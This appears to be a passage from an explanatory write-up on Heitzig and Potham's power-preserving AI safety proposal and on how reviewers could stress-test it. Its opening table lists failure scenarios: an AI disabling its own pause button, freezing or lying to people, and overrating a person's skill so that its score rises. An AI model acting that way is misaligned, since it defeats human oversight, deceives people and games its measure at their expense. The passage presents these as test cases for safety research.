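| Savings that a person can spend once | Make the person more likely to spend them | It withdraws the option |
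| An AI with a pause button | Make the AI more useful | It disables the button |
| Two people who need the same doorway | Let the AI freeze people or lie to them | One of them loses power |
| A menu for a person who makes mistakes | Have the AI overrate the person's skill | Its score rises and the person gets the wrong dish more often |

Reviewers should change one thing at a time, because a longer horizon and a new action introduced together can hide each other's effects. They should also begin without soft maximisation and let the AI search every plan. *Embedded Agency* explains that the kinds of Goodhart effect tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, with the adversarial kind last, so a proposal that works with a weak search may fail with a strong one. Once reviewers know the worst plan, they can add the limits one by one and measure how much each helps. They can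 then increase the number of harmful plans to see when the limits stop working.

Researchers cannot use small worlds to test whether the AI's model of people is accurate. They would have to ask people what they want to do, let them try with the AI's help, and compare how often they succeed with how often the AI predicted they would. If the AI regularly predicts too much success, its score overstates what people can do. It would also be a bad sign if the score rose while people used fewer of their options, or needed the AI for things they used to do by themselves.

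Heitzig and Potham call for outsiders to red-team the whole approach thoroughly, including the world model and the choice of goals, by trying to make it fail. Much of the system does not exist yet. Their paper does not cover how to train the world model, and they plan a later one on estimating power in worlds too large to solve exactly. They have not studied how one person's choices affect another person's power. In their 2025 paper, they are also unsure whether the method by which the robot learns its own behaviour would settle on an answer in large environments. They consider tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings crucial, but nobody can run them until these parts exist.
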